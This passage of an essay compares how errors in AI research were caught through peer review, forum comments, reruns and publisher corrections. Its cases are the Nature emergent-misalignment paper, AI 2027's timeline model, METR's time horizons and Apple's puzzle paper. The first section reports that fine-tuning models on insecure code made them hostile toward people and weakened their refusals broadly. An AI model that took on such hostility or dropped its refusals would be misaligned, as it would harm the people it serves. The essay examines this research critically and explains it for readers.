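The *Peer Review File* covers two rounds of reports on the *Nature* version. The first referee found the jump from insecure code to hostility toward people very surprising. The referee also called the control that gave an innocent reason for the insecure code striking, because it suggests that the model infers a motive from the examples and adopts it. But the referee objected that the manuscript mostly listed results without saying which hypotheses the experiments were meant to test.

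The second referee called the observations original "but of questionable significance". Few people would train a real product on insecure code, so the referee wanted to know whether training on other subjects also produced the effect. Without that evidence, the effect might be specific to code or to this one dataset.

Several of the second referee's points concerned the measurements. The tests used only 8 main questions and 48 others. For every model except GPT-4o, the misalignment rate on the questions registered in advance was about 3% or less. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and the referee wanted a comparison with human graders. Insecure code often contains words such as "exploit", "kill" and "payload", so the referee suggested a control with the same words in harmless code. The referee also thought the paper's comparison of the training process with grokking was poorly justified. The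 training curves diverged after about 40 steps, while grokking usually takes thousands.

Both referees wrote again after the authors had responded.

| Objection | Position after the authors' reply |
|---|---|
| The link to earlier ideas about models learning the wrong goal is unclear | The first referee was satisfied, the second wasn't |
| The manuscript doesn't separate harm as a goal from harm as a means to something else | The authors added a discussion, which satisfied the first referee |
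| There is too little evidence outside code | The authors pointed to follow-up studies with bad medical and financial advice; the second referee wanted such evidence in the paper |
| "Emergent" is a misleading word for the effect | The authors kept it; the second referee still objected |
| The authors tested no defences | The second referee still objected |

The first referee recommended acceptance and cited the amount of follow-up work as a sign of the paper's importance. The second still had substantial reservations. This referee wasn't surprised that training on one subject could weaken refusal everywhere, because earlier research had found a single direction inside language models that controls whether they refuse requests. *Nature* published the article online on 14 January 2026, about eleven months after the preprint.

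The dispute over the name shows how early publication can limit what review changes. The authors had argued for keeping "emergent misalignment" partly because other researchers were already using it. The second referee rejected that reason, since most of the other work using the term hadn't been reviewed either, and suggested that the authors explain publicly why they were changing it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) left the term out of their title, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, but still use it in the article and defend it in a section of the supplementary information as normal usage in machine learning.

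A LessWrong commenter raised a related doubt about the word "broad". *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) had reported a stronger effect with new training data. The commenter objected that this data resembled the test questions much more closely than insecure code did, because the new data and the questions both consisted of people asking for advice in plain English. On this reading, the original experiment showed a weak effect that crosses from one kind of task to another, and the new one showed a strong effect within a single kind. The commenter didn't think either result should be called broad.

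Later work answers some of the second referee's points. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports the effect on more datasets and finds that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution for the model to learn than misbehaviour confined to one subject. It also mentions a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict the original result. The survey is evidence against the complaint that the result was unsurprising, although a result can surprise people and still follow from something already known.

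In the first round, the second referee called the code complete but hadn't tried to run it. In the second round, the co-reviewer reported that it ran. That is more checking than a typical conference report mentions, but nobody in the file claims to have repeated the experiment.

### AI 2027: a forecast and a hostile rereading

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems begin to outperform the best human programmers in 2027. It came with a statistical model of when this might happen. The group released the model's code and a long description of the model, but didn't publish the forecast at a conference or in a journal first.

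That June, a pseudonymous writer called titotal went through the description and the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which he posted on LessWrong and elsewhere. One of his main objections concerned the length of task that AI systems can complete. In the version of the model that he criticised most, each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, then all the later ones together take a limited time as well:

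*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

With a first doubling of four and a half months, the curve therefore reaches infinity after 45 months, wherever it starts. The time elapsed after *n* doublings is 10*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ), where *T* is the length of the first doubling, so twenty doublings take about 39.5 months and forty take about 44.3. A system that starts with tasks a million times shorter needs 20 extra doublings but would arrive less than five months later. titotal argued that the authors had given too little reason for choosing a curve with this property.

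He also found places where the code didn't do what the description said, and a publicised graph that didn't match the model's output. A reader without the code could have questioned the curve but would have missed most of these problems.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, replied in the comments for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations, promised to fix most of them and gave him $500 in thanks. But they disagreed that his criticisms overturned the main conclusion, that such systems by 2027 were a serious possibility. At the end of 2025 the group replaced the model with a new one, which gave later dates. The change fits part of the critique, but the group also had other reasons to revise its forecast, including new data.

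*AI 2027* was among the most popular AI forecasts, so it was more likely than most to attract a careful critic. titotal's post was more like a full referee report than a comment, but it came two months after the scenario had reached a large audience.

### METR's time horizons: a correction by the publisher

The AI 2027 model relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives an AI system many tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. It then fits a curve for the chance of success against task length, and uses the curve to estimate the system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate therefore depends partly on how METR fits the curve.

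In March 2026 METR corrected its figures in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would reduce Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from the 320 minutes in METR's January table to 256.

A cut of this size matters for judging whether a model can handle a five-hour task, but it changes little about whether AI systems are improving quickly. METR had estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If the correction cut a model's horizon by 20%, the old figure was too high by log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 doublings, which is about 29 days of progress at that rate.

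METR changed its published values within about two months of the January table, while the arXiv copy of the CCS paper was not updated for nearly a year. A lab can easily correct its own website, but that doesn't change the old numbers already copied into forecasts, slides and news articles, and a lab write-up has no journal to attach a notice to the original.

### Apple's puzzles and a joke that went too far

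Mainstream machine learning also has an example of fast, public and partly wrong criticism. In June 2025, researchers at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers tested the models on puzzles of increasing size and reported that accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain size.

One puzzle asks the solver to ferry pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. In the larger versions, the boat held three people. Online critics pointed out that with a boat of that size, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The models had scored zero on these unsolvable versions. The fault was easy to confirm with pen and paper or a short program, without access to any of the models.

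The best-known rebuttal, the short arXiv paper *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listed the AI model Claude Opus as an author alongside Alex Lawsen. It made the point about the river puzzle and also argued that in the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, the models had failed because they ran out of room to write down their answers.

That second argument was partly wrong. A tower of *N* discs needs 2^*N* − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767, and listing them all would exceed the models' limits. But ten discs need only 1,023 moves, which would fit, and the models were already failing badly at about that size. The rebuttal's calculation of answer length was also wrong, because it had the length growing with the square of the number of moves, when it grows only in proportion to that number.

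Many people had shared the paper as a serious refutation before Lawsen explained that he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes. As with dsj's comment on grokking, readers saw a plausible objection before anyone had checked it, but this one reached a far larger audience. The critics' strongest point, about the impossible puzzles, was still correct.

### Which check found which fault

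| Check | What it turned up | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Comments below a post | A reversed sentence; a gap in the explanation of the banana result | Grokking, CCS |
| Conference review | Clearer writing and experiments, by Nanda's account | Grokking |
| Journal review | Few test questions, an unvalidated grader, little evidence outside code, a disputed name | Emergent misalignment |
| Outsider's rerun of the experiments | A missing baseline, an unlabelled figure, bugs in the code | CCS |
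| Later critical preprint | A loss that any yes-or-no property can satisfy | CCS |
| Outsider's reading of the code | A mismatch between code and description | AI 2027 |
| Correction by the publisher | Figures that had to come down by up to 20% | METR |
| Criticism on social media and arXiv | Puzzles with no solution, followed by errors in the rebuttal | Apple |

In these six cases, people who found faults in code or data had usually rerun something or read the code line by line. The *Nature* referees mostly asked for missing experiments. This pattern may hold more widely, but six cases are too few to show how often any of these checks works.

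All six results are famous, and most were chosen because someone had published a criticism of them. A post that nobody read closely leaves no discussion to follow, whether it was right or wrong. A search for well-documented corrections would turn up cases like these whether forum readers caught nine in ten serious errors or one in ten, because the errors they missed wouldn't appear in it. The same is true of conference review, where authors may fix a fault before anyone outside sees the paper. Estimating how often errors are caught would require checking a random sample of posts and preprints, including ones that were ignored.
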